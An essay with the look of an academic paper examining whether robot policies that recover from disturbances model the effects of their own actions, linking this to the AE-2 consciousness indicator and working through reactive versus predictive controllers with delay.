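# Recovery from perturbation as evidence that robot policies model the effects of their own actions

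## Robot policies, recovery and the consciousness indicator at stake

A robot policy is a learned function that turns a robot's observations and its instruction into actions. Engineers usually train one on recordings of people steering a robot through a task. Many of these policies recover when someone bumps the arm or moves the object halfway through, which matters for using robots outside a laboratory. Recovery is also relevant to consciousness science, because one published list of indicators of consciousness includes having a model of how a system's own outputs change its later inputs. A robot that corrects itself after a disturbance appears at first sight to have such a model.

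In *Diffusion Policy*, an early example, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm to push a T-shaped block across a table into a marked target and then park the arm's tip in a separate end zone. They used 136 demonstrations by a practiced operator, and the policy succeeded in 19 of 20 scored trials. In an episode separate from those trials, the experimenters interfered. When someone waved a hand in front of one camera for three seconds, the arm jittered, but the block still reached the target. When someone shifted the block during the robot's fine adjustments, the robot immediately began pushing from the opposite side. Someone later moved the block again while the arm was heading to the end zone, and the arm turned back, corrected the block and resumed its trip.

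Nobody had demonstrated that last maneuver, and Chi and colleagues suggested that the policy may be able to "synthesize novel behavior" when it meets unfamiliar observations. They describe a single episode, give no success rate for it, and report no such test of the competing methods. One episode is enough to establish that a cloned policy can recover in this way, but it is harder to establish why it recovered.

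The block-pushing network performed one task, while policies in late 2026 cover many tasks and often several kinds of robot. Most are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers build by taking a pretrained vision-language model, a network that answers questions about pictures, and adapting it to output robot actions. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026, and Parada (2026) presents it as the company's most capable VLA. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes another VLA, trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories. Physical Intelligence published π0.7 in April and opened its latest models to outside developers in October (Physical Intelligence, *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) describes a newer family, world-action models (WAMs), as predicting video frames as well as actions.

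### How a policy runs

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe one current policy in detail in *π0.7*. An observation consists of the robot's joint positions and images from up to four cameras, with up to six frames of history spaced a second apart. The instruction is text, such as "peel vegetables" together with the current subtask, "pick up the peeler". The policy can also receive images, generated by a separate model, of how the scene should look a little later. The network uses these inputs to compute an action chunk, a short sequence of actions predicted at once. Each chunk has 50 actions, which amount to one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 actions before switching to a new chunk computed from a newer observation.

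Control is open-loop when commands run to completion without any new observation affecting them, and closed-loop when sensor readings affect later commands. A policy that works in chunks runs open-loop within the executed part of each chunk and closed-loop from one chunk to the next. The length of the open-loop stretch varies. For π0.7 on a 50-command robot, it is 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. *CLIFT* (2026), which adapts Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device model to humanoid robots, uses chunks of 1.6 seconds and replans only at the end of each chunk. If someone moves a cup just after such a chunk begins, the policy does not adjust the arm's targets in response for most of the 1.6 seconds. In simulation, Chi and colleagues found that executing several actions per chunk kept the movement consistent, but long stretches made the robot slow to react. Eight steps worked best on most tasks.

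On the real block-pushing robot, the policy took in two observations and output 16 actions, of which the robot executed six, at ten per second. A new chunk of actions therefore began about every 0.6 seconds. The robot could respond "immediately" to the shove without the policy anticipating it or even detecting that it had happened. The policy only had to receive the next pair of observations, which showed the block in its new place, and output a sensible push from there.

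A second, faster control loop usually runs beneath the policy. π0.7 outputs target positions, and a simple controller drives the joints toward them, pushing harder the further off they are. If someone knocks the arm aside, that controller starts to push back before the policy has computed a response. On the *CLIFT* humanoid, a separately trained whole-body controller keeps the robot balanced while the VLA issues coarse targets. So when a bumped robot returns to its path, a component other than the policy may have made the correction. The shifted block is clearer evidence about the policy. A controller that tracks arm positions has no information about where the block is, so the change of direction had to come from the policy.

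### Learning from demonstrations

The block-pushing policy came out of behavior cloning, which means training a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the objective as choosing the parameters $\theta$ that maximize

$$\sum_{(h_t,\,g,\,a_t)} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, g),$$

where $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions up to time $t$, $g$ is the task, and $a_t$ is the action the demonstrator took. In words, training makes the demonstrator's action as probable as possible given the task and what came before. The observation that followed the action, $o_{t+1}$, never appears as something to predict. The same recordings could supply it. Zhu sets out a second dataset of triples $(h_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$, which is what one would use to train a model of what actions do, and behavior cloning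 has no use for that prediction target.

The method has a known weakness. Demonstrations mostly cover situations that a competent person gets into, so a policy's own small errors carry the robot into situations that the demonstrations cover poorly. Further errors are more likely there, and over a long task they can compound. A shove can put the robot in such a situation immediately. The block-pushing robot's recovery is notable because one might have expected it to struggle.

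Current training data are often richer than this. Ai and colleagues also trained π0.7 on failed episodes, on runs by earlier models, and on runs in which a human stepped in. They labeled the data for speed, quality and mistakes so that the policy would not average good behavior with bad, and at run time they prompt it with the highest quality score and with "mistake" set to false. Such data should make recovery more common, but they also make it harder to claim that the policy had no example of a particular recovery to copy. Someone can check a dataset of 136 demonstrations for such an example, but checking a corpus drawn from many robots, homes and earlier policies is close to hopeless.

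### Where consciousness comes in

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a method for assessing whether an AI system might be conscious, meaning that it has subjective experience. They start from scientific theories of consciousness, most of which rest on research with humans. Each theory ties consciousness to some function. Global workspace theory, for example, ties it to a limited-capacity workspace whose contents become available to many specialized subsystems at once. Butlin and colleagues restate such functions in computational terms to produce a list of 14 indicator properties. They consider a system with more of these properties more likely to be conscious. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) describes the method similarly, using indicators to inform credences about particular systems.

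To get from brains to machines, Butlin and colleagues assume computational functionalism, the thesis that performing the right kind of computation is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They call it mainstream but disputed, and adopt it as a working hypothesis for pragmatic reasons. If it is true, consciousness in AI is possible in principle, and studying how a system works is relevant to whether it is conscious. Rival views do not guarantee either point. The assumption also affects the list, because they exclude integrated information theory, a prominent theory of consciousness, as incompatible with it.

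AE-2, one of the two indicators under agency and embodiment, concerns modeling how outputs affect inputs and using that model in perception or control. Butlin and colleagues' method looks at how a system works inside. They distrust behavioral tests because developers can train AI systems to mimic human behavior while the systems work in very different ways. A robot arm that corrects its own course seems an obvious candidate for AE-2, but this concern applies to it if it was trained by behavior cloning, which is training to mimic human behavior. When a cloned policy pushes the block from the side a person would have chosen, it is doing what it was trained to do, and the resemblance doesn't directly show whether it models the effects of its actions.

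### Two explanations of the block episode

If the correction was reactive, the policy produced the push from the opposite side using only the current observation and the goal, without any prediction of the push's effect. If it was predictive, the policy produced that push because its computation included some estimate of where the block would go.

The study itself offers something to both sides. Earlier work had used diffusion models to generate actions and future states together. Chi and colleagues chose to generate only the actions, given the observations, because leaving out future states made the network faster and its actions more accurate. So no part of the policy's output is a forecast of the block's position, which fits the reactive explanation. Yet they also argue that a policy which predicts several actions ahead must implicitly learn some of the task's dynamics, and they show it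 for a simple linear case. Let the state $s_t$ (say, the block's distance from its target) change according to

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + w_t,$$

where $A$ describes how the state evolves by itself, $B$ what an action does to it, and $w_t$ is random noise. Let the demonstrator always act by the rule $a_t = -K s_t$. A policy that predicts a single action need only learn $K$. To predict the action $t'$ steps later, the best it can do is output $-K(A - BK)^{t'} s_t$, and this expression has the dynamics in it.

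The derivation is correct, but it doesn't establish as much as the predictive explanation needs. Besides $K$, the policy only has to learn the combined quantity $A - BK$, which describes how the state changes under the demonstrator's rule. Suppose $K = 0.5$. The combined value is 0.5 when $A = 1$ and $B = 1$, and also when $A = 0.75$ and $B = 0.5$. Given the same starting points and the same noise, demonstrations from the two setups are identical, and a policy cloned from either will output the same chunks, even though a given command has twice the effect in one setup as in the other. Such a policy has learned where the state usually goes next, but not how much its own actions contribute to that. Real block-pushing is not linear, and a richer set of demonstrations might separate $A$ from $B$, so the example does not prove that the 2023 policy was reactive. It does show that implicit knowledge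 of dynamics is weaker than a model of one's own effects.

Another task in the same study gives weak evidence that the policy only reacts to the current scene. A two-armed robot unrolling a mat sometimes missed its first grasp and then got stuck repeating the same behavior. A reactive policy would probably do this, because a missed grasp hardly changes the scene and so hardly changes the action. The evidence is weak because a policy that models the effects of its actions, but models grasping poorly, could get stuck in the same way.

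Whether a policy recovers, whether it models the effects of its actions, and whether it is conscious are separate questions. Recovery is a behavior, which researchers can measure by disturbing the robot many times and counting how often it recovers. Whether the policy models the effects of its actions depends on the computation behind that behavior. Either can occur without the other. A toy with a weighted base rights itself after every push but models nothing, while a robot with an excellent model of its own arm may still fail to recover because its gripper is too weak to hold the object.

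A robot policy that clearly modeled the effects of its actions, and used that model to steer, would have one of the 14 indicator properties that Butlin and colleagues listed in 2023. Whether it was conscious would depend on much more, including which theories of consciousness are right and whether computational functionalism is true. Butlin and colleagues thought standard machine learning methods could produce most of the properties individually, but they found no existing system that was a strong candidate for consciousness.

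## What it means to model the effects of one's own outputs

Butlin and colleagues define AE-2 as "Modeling output-input contingencies, including some systematic effects", and they add the condition of "using this model in perception or control". They warn that their indicator descriptions contain ambiguities, and that applying one to a particular system usually takes some interpretation. Whether a robot that recovers from a shove satisfies AE-2 depends mostly on what counts as modeling.

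### The wording of AE-2

An output-input contingency is a regular way in which a system's outputs change its later inputs. When a robot policy commands the wrist to turn, the picture from a wrist camera rotates by an amount that depends on the command. The hardware would produce this regularity whatever program ran the arm, but modeling it is up to the program. Butlin and colleagues say that one could also call an output-input model a "forward model", the engineering term for a model that predicts the next state or observation from the present one and a specified action.

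The phrase "some systematic effects" describes what the model must cover. Turning one's head shifts the visual scene directly and in much the same way every time. Knocking over a glass also changes what one sees, but less directly, and the result depends on the glass. The model has to cover only some effects, so a robot could meet the requirement by modeling how commands move its own hand across its camera image, even if it modeled the sliding of blocks poorly.

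The last phrase concerns how the system uses the model. In perception, a system that predicts how its own movement will change its input can attribute the remaining change to the world. In control, the model predicts the limb's position at each moment, and the system can compare that prediction with its senses or its goal during the movement. Butlin and colleagues cite as a good example a 2021 system by Friedrich and colleagues that steered simple virtual bodies despite delayed sensory input. It combined a forward model with the delayed input to estimate the body's current position, and used that estimate to steer.

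Butlin and colleagues hold that using a model of one's outputs' effects to plan is not enough for embodiment. The Go program AlphaGo had such a model, and it chose moves by searching through possible continuations and evaluating the positions it expected. They count AlphaGo as an agent but not as embodied. One of their reasons is that its opponent's moves may affect every input it receives, so its model need not represent direct and systematic effects. This reason seems weak, since a stone that AlphaGo places is almost always still there when it next sees the board. The exclusion rests mainly on their other reason, which is that systems without bodies can also evaluate possible moves in advance, whereas only systems with bodies can correct a limb in mid-movement.

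Planning and control are hard to separate in robots. A robot that simulates twenty candidate action chunks every half second and executes the best one is searching through options, as AlphaGo did, but it is also guiding a limb from moment to moment. Similarly, Butlin and colleagues think it uncertain whether the output-input models that help some quadrotor drones learn to fly are used for control or planning.

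AE-2 does not mention a physical body because it assumes computational functionalism, the view that two systems that perform the same computations must be alike in whether they are conscious. A program whose inputs do not depend on its outputs could, by luck, receive exactly the inputs that a robot's program would receive. It would then perform the same computations, so functionalism rules out any condition that only the robot meets. Butlin and colleagues therefore place the condition on the system's model, not on its surroundings. A program that steers a virtual character can qualify, and so can one whose model rests on coincidences in its past observations, although in a sense it misrepresents itself as embodied. By the same reasoning, attaching a policy to a robot arm does not by itself give it the indicator.

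### Hurley on having a perspective

AE-2 draws on two related lines of philosophical work. In her 1998 book *Consciousness in Action*, the philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a conscious subject has a perspective, which means in part that what the subject perceives depends systematically on what it does, and vice versa. Anything with a movable sensor meets this condition, but Hurley added that having a perspective also involves "keeping track, even if not in conceptual terms" of how perception depends on action. *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism*, a paper reconstructing her view, quotes the passage at length.

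Butlin and colleagues explain how keeping track of the effects of its own outputs would help a system that moves around identify why its input changed. The input can change because the world changed, because the system moved itself, or because something else moved it. The system's own movements correlate with its commands, so if it has learned what its commands do, it can predict their effects on its input. If someone pushes it, the input changes in a way typical of movement, but no command accounts for the change.

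Recovery experiments produce both kinds of outside interference. Moving the block changes the world, and bumping the arm moves the robot. A policy with a perspective in Hurley's sense could distinguish either change from one it had caused itself, but recovery rarely requires this. To push a block to its target, the robot needs to detect where the block is now, and its next push is usually the same whether a bystander or its own earlier push put the block there.

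In her later paper *The shared circuits model (SCM)* (2008), Hurley described how this ability might arise from simpler machinery. She started with a thermostat, which compares the room's temperature with a target, adjusts the heat and measures again. Its reading combines the effect of its own heating with outside effects such as nightfall, and it has no way to separate the two. She then added an efference copy (an internal copy of the outgoing command) and a forward model, which is a learned mapping from that copy to the input that normally follows. By comparing the expected input with the actual input, the system can separate the effects of its own actions from other changes.

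Together with the 1998 book, this suggests that an ordinary thermostat does not keep track of anything in the relevant sense, even though it continually corrects errors. Hurley also required more than AE-2 does. According to *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism*, she tied a unified perspective to the ability to use what one perceives in forming intentions, as when someone sees cake on the table and decides to eat it. Butlin and colleagues cover agency under other indicators.

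### The missile

The other line of work is the sensorimotor theory of perception. O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, proposed that seeing is a way of exploring the world that depends on knowing "sensorimotor contingencies", the rules by which movements change sensory stimulation. When you walk forward, the pattern of light on the retina expands. When you blink, the visual input disappears but sounds continue. This knowledge is practical, in that people can't list how a curved surface should distort as their eyes move across it, but new glasses make the world look wrong for a while because the usual rules no longer hold. Noë (2006), in *Precis of Action in perception*, similarly describes perceivers as implicitly understanding how movement affects sensory stimulation.

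O'Regan and Noë illustrate mastery of these rules with a missile homing in on an airplane. If the missile turns left, the image of the target shifts to the right. If it slows down, the image shrinks in a predictable way. Because the guidance system has to adapt to these changes to stay on target, they write that it "knows all about" the input-output relationships of airplane tracking, or "has mastery over" them. A broken guidance system still registers the image but does not use it properly. They also think mastery depends on purpose. The same guidance system installed in a fairground ride would have to produce scary lunges, and so master different rules.

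This is the same kind of correction that the block-pushing robot made. If the missile's tracking is enough for mastery, then recovery from a moved block is too. But O'Regan and Noë do not think mastery is enough for awareness. Their example is a driver deep in conversation who keeps adjusting steering and speed to traffic without noticing it. With respect to the unnoticed parts of the scene, the driver is "no different from an automatic pilot". To be visually aware of the color of the car ahead, the driver must also use that exercise of mastery in thought and planning. The missile cannot meet this condition because it does not think or plan.

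In a commentary published alongside the paper, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio described a robot that plays ping-pong by sight, learns its own sensorimotor contingencies, and uses them to win, but not by too many points. The robot seemed to them to meet every condition in the theory, but they found it implausible that it had even modest visual experience. O'Regan and Noë agreed about the robot and attributed its lack of experience to its simplicity. They said it lacks intentions, concepts and language, and that its mastery of the contingencies is crude compared with an animal's. A robot that used its mastery to engage with the world in a thoughtful and adaptable way would, they claimed, have at least primitive visual experience. They also doubted that a machine without a body could have the relevant know-how, so their theory is stricter than AE-2 on this point.

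O'Regan and Noë treat planning as part of what turns mere tracking into awareness, while Butlin and colleagues set it aside because it does not show embodiment. These positions are compatible, since AE-2 covers only embodiment and other indicators on the list cover reasoning and belief. But it follows that even the theory behind AE-2 does not support treating successful tracking alone as a sign of consciousness.

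### Two kinds of prediction

A system can predict its next input without predicting what its own action will do. Let $h$ be the history of observations and actions so far, and $o'$ the next observation. A passive prediction is

$$P(o' \mid h),$$

the probability of each possible next observation given the history. An action-conditioned prediction is

$$P(o' \mid h, do(a)),$$

the probability of each next observation if the system performs action $a$. The $do$ notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. It means that someone sets the action, as opposed to merely finding out that it occurred.

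When the choice of action depends only on the history, a simple formula connects the two predictions:

$$P(o' \mid h) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\, P(o' \mid h, do(a)),$$

where $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the policy chooses $a$. The passive prediction is thus an average over what the policy usually does. Suppose that in a certain situation a robot pushes a block to the left nine times in ten and otherwise holds still. A push moves the block left with probability 0.9, and if the arm holds still the block stays put. The passive prediction that the block will move left is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

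If the block is instead on an unreliable conveyor belt that carries it left 81% of the time whatever the arm does, the passive prediction is still 0.81, even though the robot's actions no longer matter. An action-conditioned model gives 0.9 for pushing and 0 for holding still on the table, and 0.81 for both on the belt. Only an action-conditioned model represents how the outcome depends on the action, which is what AE-2 is about. A network can be excellent at forecasting video of a robot at work without representing that dependence.

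Recording the actions helps but does not always solve the problem. Suppose a person steering a robot to collect training data sees a colleague reach for the block from outside the camera's view, and stops the arm so the colleague can slide the block away. If this happens often, the recordings will show blocks moving just after the arm stops. A network trained on them to predict $o'$ from $h$ and $a$ will predict that blocks move whenever the robot stops, even though stopping does not cause the movement.

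O'Regan and Noë imagine learners who avoid this trap. Engineers are steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the *Titanic* when a sea monster scrambles the control cable, so the levers and displays no longer work as they did. The engineers learn what each lever does by pulling it and watching what changes on the panel. Because they choose when to pull, rather than being prompted by some hidden event, they can attribute the change to the lever.

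A system that correctly predicts the effects of its actions does not satisfy AE-2 unless it also uses those predictions in the way AE-2 requires. Butlin and colleagues discuss networks that predict video conditional on the system's outputs, and judge that this falls short of the perceptual use they have in mind. The system would also have to interpret the changes that cannot be predicted from its outputs.

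### Three readings of "modeling"

The sources support at least three readings of AE-2, each more demanding than the one before.

- On the liberal reading, a system models output-input contingencies if its dispositions are tuned to them, meaning that it responds to its inputs in ways that work because its outputs have the effects they do.
- On the intermediate reading, it must have internal states that carry action-conditioned predictions.
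- On the strict reading, it must also use those predictions to select or adjust its actions.

An ordinary thermostat models the effects of its outputs only on the liberal reading. It switches the heater on when the room is cold, which works because heaters warm rooms. The same rule would make a cold room colder if the thermostat were wired to an air conditioner. The thermostat fails on the other two readings because nothing inside it represents the temperature the room would reach if the heater ran for ten more minutes. Hurley describes an improved thermostat that predicts the effect of its own heating and turns the heat down before the room reaches the target, to avoid overshooting. This thermostat meets the strict reading, but from the outside it may be hard to tell from an ordinary one set a degree too low.

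The missile also qualifies under the liberal reading. A simple rule, such as turning toward the side to which the target's image has drifted, would produce much of its tracking. O'Regan and Noë don't say whether the missile makes predictions, so their example does not show whether it meets the stronger readings. In another commentary on their paper, Robert Van Gulick pointed out that real cruise missiles navigate by matching images of the ground against stored maps, and argued that these maps are representations. He seems right, but a map of the terrain alone does not model what the missile's own commands do. The missile would have such a model if it used its commanded heading and speed to work out which part of the map should come into view next.

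A robot arm that pushes a displaced block from the correct side passes on the liberal reading. To pass on the intermediate reading, its policy would need internal states that change with the candidate push while the history stays the same, and that correspond to where each push would send the block. On the strict reading, those states must also affect which push the robot makes. A world-action model could pass on the intermediate reading but fail on the strict one if it predicted a different video for each candidate action chunk while the part of the network that outputs actions did not use those videos.

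AlphaGo used its predictions to select actions, so it too passes on the strict reading. Butlin and colleagues still deny it AE-2 because of the kind of effects it modeled and how it used its model of them. These further conditions are easier for a robot arm to meet. Many effects of motor commands are direct and systematic, and a policy that adjusted a moving hand based on its predictions would be using them for control.

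### When a disposition counts as a model

Philosophers who study mental representation have long argued about what separates a model from a tuned response. In his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, William Ramsey posed what he called the job description challenge, which is that anyone who calls an internal state a representation must say what it does in the system that makes it one, and the label must help explain something. According to Sprevak's review of the book, Ramsey thought that most states that cognitive scientists call representations fail this test and can be redescribed as causal relays or dispositions with little loss to the science.

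The challenge is serious for the block-pushing robot. When the image shows the block to the left of its target, certain units in the network activate and produce a push to the right. If nothing else is happening, calling those units a model of the push's effects explains nothing further. Even if the policy must contain information about the effects of pushing for its pushes to work, it need not predict those effects. A thermostat's rule works because the engineer who chose it knew what heaters do, but the rule contains no prediction of the result.

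One account of representation in Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) helps specify what more a model would need. On this account, internal states represent partly because relations among them correspond to relations among things in the world. The system can exploit that correspondence only if its processing is sensitive to the internal relations. For example, a robot's network might hold internal states for several candidate pushes, ordered by how far each push would move the block. An observer might find such an order in almost any large network, but the network would be using it as a model only if its choice of push depended on the order, so that disturbing the order changed the choice in the expected way.

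Ward (2026) proposes a related test for directive states, which specify what to bring about. In Ward's view, such a state is a representation only when the system can decouple it from particular behaviors, because calling it a representation then helps explain how the system reaches one outcome by different routes. Van Gulick made a similar point about vision in general, arguing that as organisms move beyond links that serve one behavior, they develop structures that carry information in a form they can apply to many behaviors. A forecast of where the block will go looks more like a model if the same internal state also helps the robot choose a gentler push, notice that a push has failed, and move its other hand out of the way.

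None of this is generally accepted. Tonneau, who also reviewed Ramsey's book, quotes a complaint that cognitive scientists hold extremely conflicting views on whether the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates the speed of a steam engine, is representational. *Representation Re-construed* defends a fairly broad notion of representation against Ramsey, but restricts it to systems that we construe as organisms. This restriction might exclude the governor and the thermostat, but it helps less with a robot arm, because people disagree about whether to regard one as anything like an organism.

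### How liberal a reading AE-2 allows

The best argument for the liberal reading is that the sensorimotor theory is about practical skill. O'Regan and Noë reject the idea that vision works by building an inner picture of the world. They quote with approval Gilbert Ryle's account of someone looking at a thimble, who is prepared for how it would look from closer up but does not have to forecast it. If readiness is enough, then requiring explicit forecasts from a robot holds it to a higher standard than people are held to under the theory. Engineers' vocabulary gives some further support. Hurley notes that they call the mapping from a target and the current input to an output an "inverse model", and even a thermostat implements one.

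But an inverse model runs from the desired result back to the command, while the forward model in AE-2 runs from the command to its result. O'Regan and Noë also don't accept every tuned response as full mastery. Replying to critics who accused them of behaviorism, they wrote that the brain must do more than link stimuli to responses. They compared someone who has adapted to goggles that reverse the visual field with someone who has just put them on. The same movements produce the same changes in stimulation for both people, but only the first has mastered the new rules. They added that what matters is knowing what potential movements would do. That sounds closer to $P(o' \mid h, do(a))$ than to a fixed response.

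Vittorio Gallese and Christian Keysers, commenting on the same paper, went further and asked how we could know that an intended action is going wrong without an inner representation of what it should look like. Their argument proves less than they suggest, because detecting an error doesn't require a prediction. A thermostat detects that a room is still too cold by comparing the temperature with its target.

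The text of the 2023 report counts more heavily against the liberal reading. Butlin and colleagues reject a textbook definition of an agent, as anything that one can view as sensing and acting on its environment, because thermostats meet it, which makes it too liberal for their purposes. They are unlikely to want an embodiment indicator that thermostats also meet. The liberal reading also makes the words "using this model" redundant, since a disposition to respond in a certain way is already a form of control. An indicator may be easy to satisfy and still belong on the list, and Butlin and colleagues do say that some of theirs may be necessary for consciousness without making it much more likely, but AE-2 is not among their examples. The strict reading best fits their definition and their conditions about systematic effects and about perception or control.

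What recovery can show depends on what counts as modeling. Repeated recovery from many block positions is strong evidence of tuned dispositions, because a policy that pushed at random would rarely get the block to its target. On the liberal reading, this is nearly enough to show that the policy models the effects of its actions. But on that reading, so do thermostats, homing missiles and almost every other working controller.

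On the strict reading, the comparison is between a policy that uses predictions about its own actions and one that has only well-tuned dispositions, and we would expect both to recover. Moving a block gives the robot a new starting point but doesn't change the effects of its pushes, so dispositions learned from demonstrations with blocks in many positions will still work. Recovery does rule out a policy that replays a fixed motion regardless of where the block is. A disposition to push the block whenever it is off target would also have sent the arm back from the end zone in 2023. That return looks like better evidence of prediction because nobody had demonstrated the maneuver, but the policy could have learned the disposition from the earlier part of the task.

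## Reactive and predictive correction compared

A robot can return a displaced block to its target through either reactive correction, which doesn't involve predicting what a command will do, or predictive correction, which does. A robot simple enough to work out by hand shows why both can succeed and when they start to behave differently.

### A gripper on a rail

Suppose a gripper slides along a rail toward a goal. Let $e_t$ be its distance from the goal at step $t$, in centimeters, with negative values once it has gone past. At each step a controller issues a command $u_t$, and the distance changes according to

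$$e_{t+1} = e_t - b\,u_t.$$

The number $b$ determines how much a command changes the next reading, so it is this robot's only output-input contingency. Here $b = 1$, so a command of 5 moves the gripper 5 cm.

A reactive controller could use the rule $u_t = 0.8\,e_t$, where $e_t$ is the gripper's distance from its goal and $u_t$ is the movement the controller commands. Engineers call 0.8 the gain, which is the ratio of the correction to the error. If someone bumps the gripper 8 cm away from its goal, the controller commands a movement of 6.4 cm, which leaves 1.6 cm. It then commands 1.28 cm, which leaves 0.32 cm.

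A predictive controller could instead contain a forward model, $\hat e_{t+1} = e_t - \hat b\,u$, where $\hat b$ is its estimate of $b$. It tests candidate commands on the model and issues the one that should leave a fifth of the present error. When the error is 8 cm, the model predicts 3 cm for a command of 5 and 1 cm for a command of 7. The controller issues 6.4, for which the model predicts the required 1.6 cm. On the next step it issues 1.28.

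The two controllers recover identically from a bump of any size, because the predictive controller solves $e - \hat b u = e/5$ with $\hat b = 1$, which always gives $u = 0.8e$, the same correction the reactive controller makes. Repeating the experiment therefore would not distinguish them. Even reversing the sign of $b$ would do so only if the predictive controller then revised its estimate $\hat b$.

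The two controllers differ in how easily they could adapt to a different task. If the task changes so that the gripper should approach more gently and only halve the error at each step, the predictive controller can find the command $0.5e$ with the model it already has. The reactive controller must be given a new gain or learn one. A bump does not test this difference, because the task stays the same.

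### Adding a delay

Cameras and computation take time, so a controller usually works from a slightly old observation. Suppose the delay is two steps, so the controller receives $e_{t-2}$ at step $t$. The bump happens at step 0, and the first reading of 8 arrives at step 2. The reactive controller commands 6.4, and the gripper moves to 1.6 cm from the goal.

The next two readings date from steps 1 and 2, before the gripper had moved back, so they also show 8 cm. The controller therefore commands 6.4 cm twice more, which drives the gripper past the goal to −4.8 cm and then to −11.2 cm. By the time the readings show the overshoot, the gripper is more than 12 cm past the goal. It then swings back to 17 cm past the goal in the original direction, and the swings keep growing.

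The predictive controller can avoid this by accounting for its pending commands, the ones whose effects the old reading doesn't show yet. It estimates the present error as

$$\hat e_t = e_{t-2} - \hat b\,(u_{t-2} + u_{t-1})$$

and commands 0.8 of that estimate. At step 3 the reading is still 8, but the controller has already sent a command of 6.4, so it estimates 1.6 and commands 1.28. At step 4 the reading is 8 yet again, the pending commands add up to 7.68, and the estimate is 0.32. Apart from the initial wait, the gripper recovers exactly as it did without the delay.

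A reactive controller can also handle the delay if its gain is lower, so the delay is a weaker test for prediction than it first appears. The last column below shows the error for a reactive controller that commands only 0.2 times the delayed reading.

| Step | Reactive, gain 0.8 | Predictive | Reactive, gain 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 6.40 |
| 4 | −4.80 | 0.32 | 4.80 |
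| 5 | −11.20 | 0.06 | 3.20 |
| 6 | −12.48 | 0.01 | 1.92 |
| 7 | −8.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 10.30 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 17.22 | 0.00 | −0.26 |

The low-gain controller needs six commands to get within 0.32 cm, where the predictive one needs two, but it does get there and it stays there. In general, a reactive controller with gain $k$ and this delay produces errors that follow $e_{t+1} = e_t - k\,e_{t-2}$. Trying solutions of the form $e_t = z^t$ gives

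$$z^3 - z^2 + k = 0,$$

and the error dies out when every root $z$ has a magnitude below 1. For positive gains, this happens when $k$ is below $2\sin(\pi/10)$, or about 0.62. In *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control*, Bingham (2021) describes lowering the gain as the classic engineering cure for instability caused by delay.

Recovering despite a delay therefore does not establish that a controller predicts anything, but the speed of recovery is more informative. The same equation implies that the best fixed gain, about 0.15, removes a third of the error per step in the long run, while the predictive controller removes four fifths. A gripper that repeatedly settled in two corrections under this delay could not be using a fixed gain on the delayed reading alone. Applying this argument to a real robot requires knowing the delay and what other information the controller receives.

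That second requirement is harder to meet than it looks. Multiplying out the predictive controller's rule with $\hat b = 1$ gives

$$u_t = 0.8\,e_{t-2} - 0.8\,u_{t-2} - 0.8\,u_{t-1}.$$

This formula takes one old reading and two old commands, each with a fixed coefficient. A network could learn the three coefficients and behave the same way without computing $\hat e_t$ as a separate quantity. Whether such a network has a forward model depends on what counts as "modeling", but unlike the reactive rule, it uses its own past commands in a way that reflects their effects. A policy cannot use this formula if it receives neither its past commands nor anything that reveals them.

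*Internal feedback in the cortical perception-action loop enables fast and accurate behavior* (2022) derives the optimal controller for a similar tracking problem with delayed sensing. That controller needs internal feedback, which adjusts the delayed signals for actions taken during the delay. This requirement applies to optimal performance, and a slow robot can eventually reach its goal without performing optimally.

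Bingham shows that a controller can also tolerate delay if it bases the correction on a different quantity. In a simulated reach to a target 40 cm away, a controller used the hand's relative distance from the target, much as the gripper uses $e$. With a delay of 30 milliseconds, the hand oscillated with growing swings. Bingham then replaced distance with a visual measure of the time left until the hand meets the target, and had the controller keep the rate of change of that time proportional to the time itself. With a 50-millisecond delay, this reach was stable and arrived about 100 milliseconds later than it did without the delay. It was also stable with delays of 100 milliseconds or more.

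Bingham concludes that stable reaching does not require an internal model, because the eyes can pick up the time to contact during the movement. This is a kind of prediction of when contact will happen if the motion continues, but it isn't a forward model because it does not compare the effects of different commands. However, Bingham's equations include no noise, and noise is another reason a controller might need to predict.

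### The parts of a predictive controller

The gripper's controller must record its pending commands in order to subtract them. This record is the efference copy that Hurley added to her thermostat, and the forward model turns it into an expected reading. A third part, the comparator, subtracts the expected reading from the actual one.

The difference between the expected and actual readings shows how much of a change the controller's command does not account for. Suppose there is no delay, the gripper is 8 cm from its goal, and the controller commands a move of 6.4 cm toward it. The expected reading is then 1.6 cm. If the actual reading is also 1.6 cm, the command accounts for the whole change. If it is 4.6 cm, something else has moved the gripper 3 cm back or kept it from moving the full distance.

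People seem to make a similar separation when they move their eyes. The scene appears to stay still even though its image sweeps across the retina. If you press gently on the side of one eyeball, the scene appears to jump, because the image moves without the usual command to the eye muscles.

The gripper, like the block-pushing robot, can recover without distinguishing an outside push from its own error. At 4.6 cm, both controllers issue the same command, 3.68. The distinction would matter if the robot had to stop when a person touched it, or wait until the person had finished pushing. Behaving differently after an outside push than after an equally large error of its own would be better evidence of a comparator than merely returning to the goal.

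The difference can also mean that the model is wrong. If $b$ were really 0.5, a command of 6.4 would leave the gripper at 4.8 instead of 1.6, which on a single trial would look much like a push. The two causes can be told apart over several trials, because an error in $\hat b$ produces a difference that grows with the size of the command and disappears when the command is zero, whereas a person may push the gripper while it is holding still.

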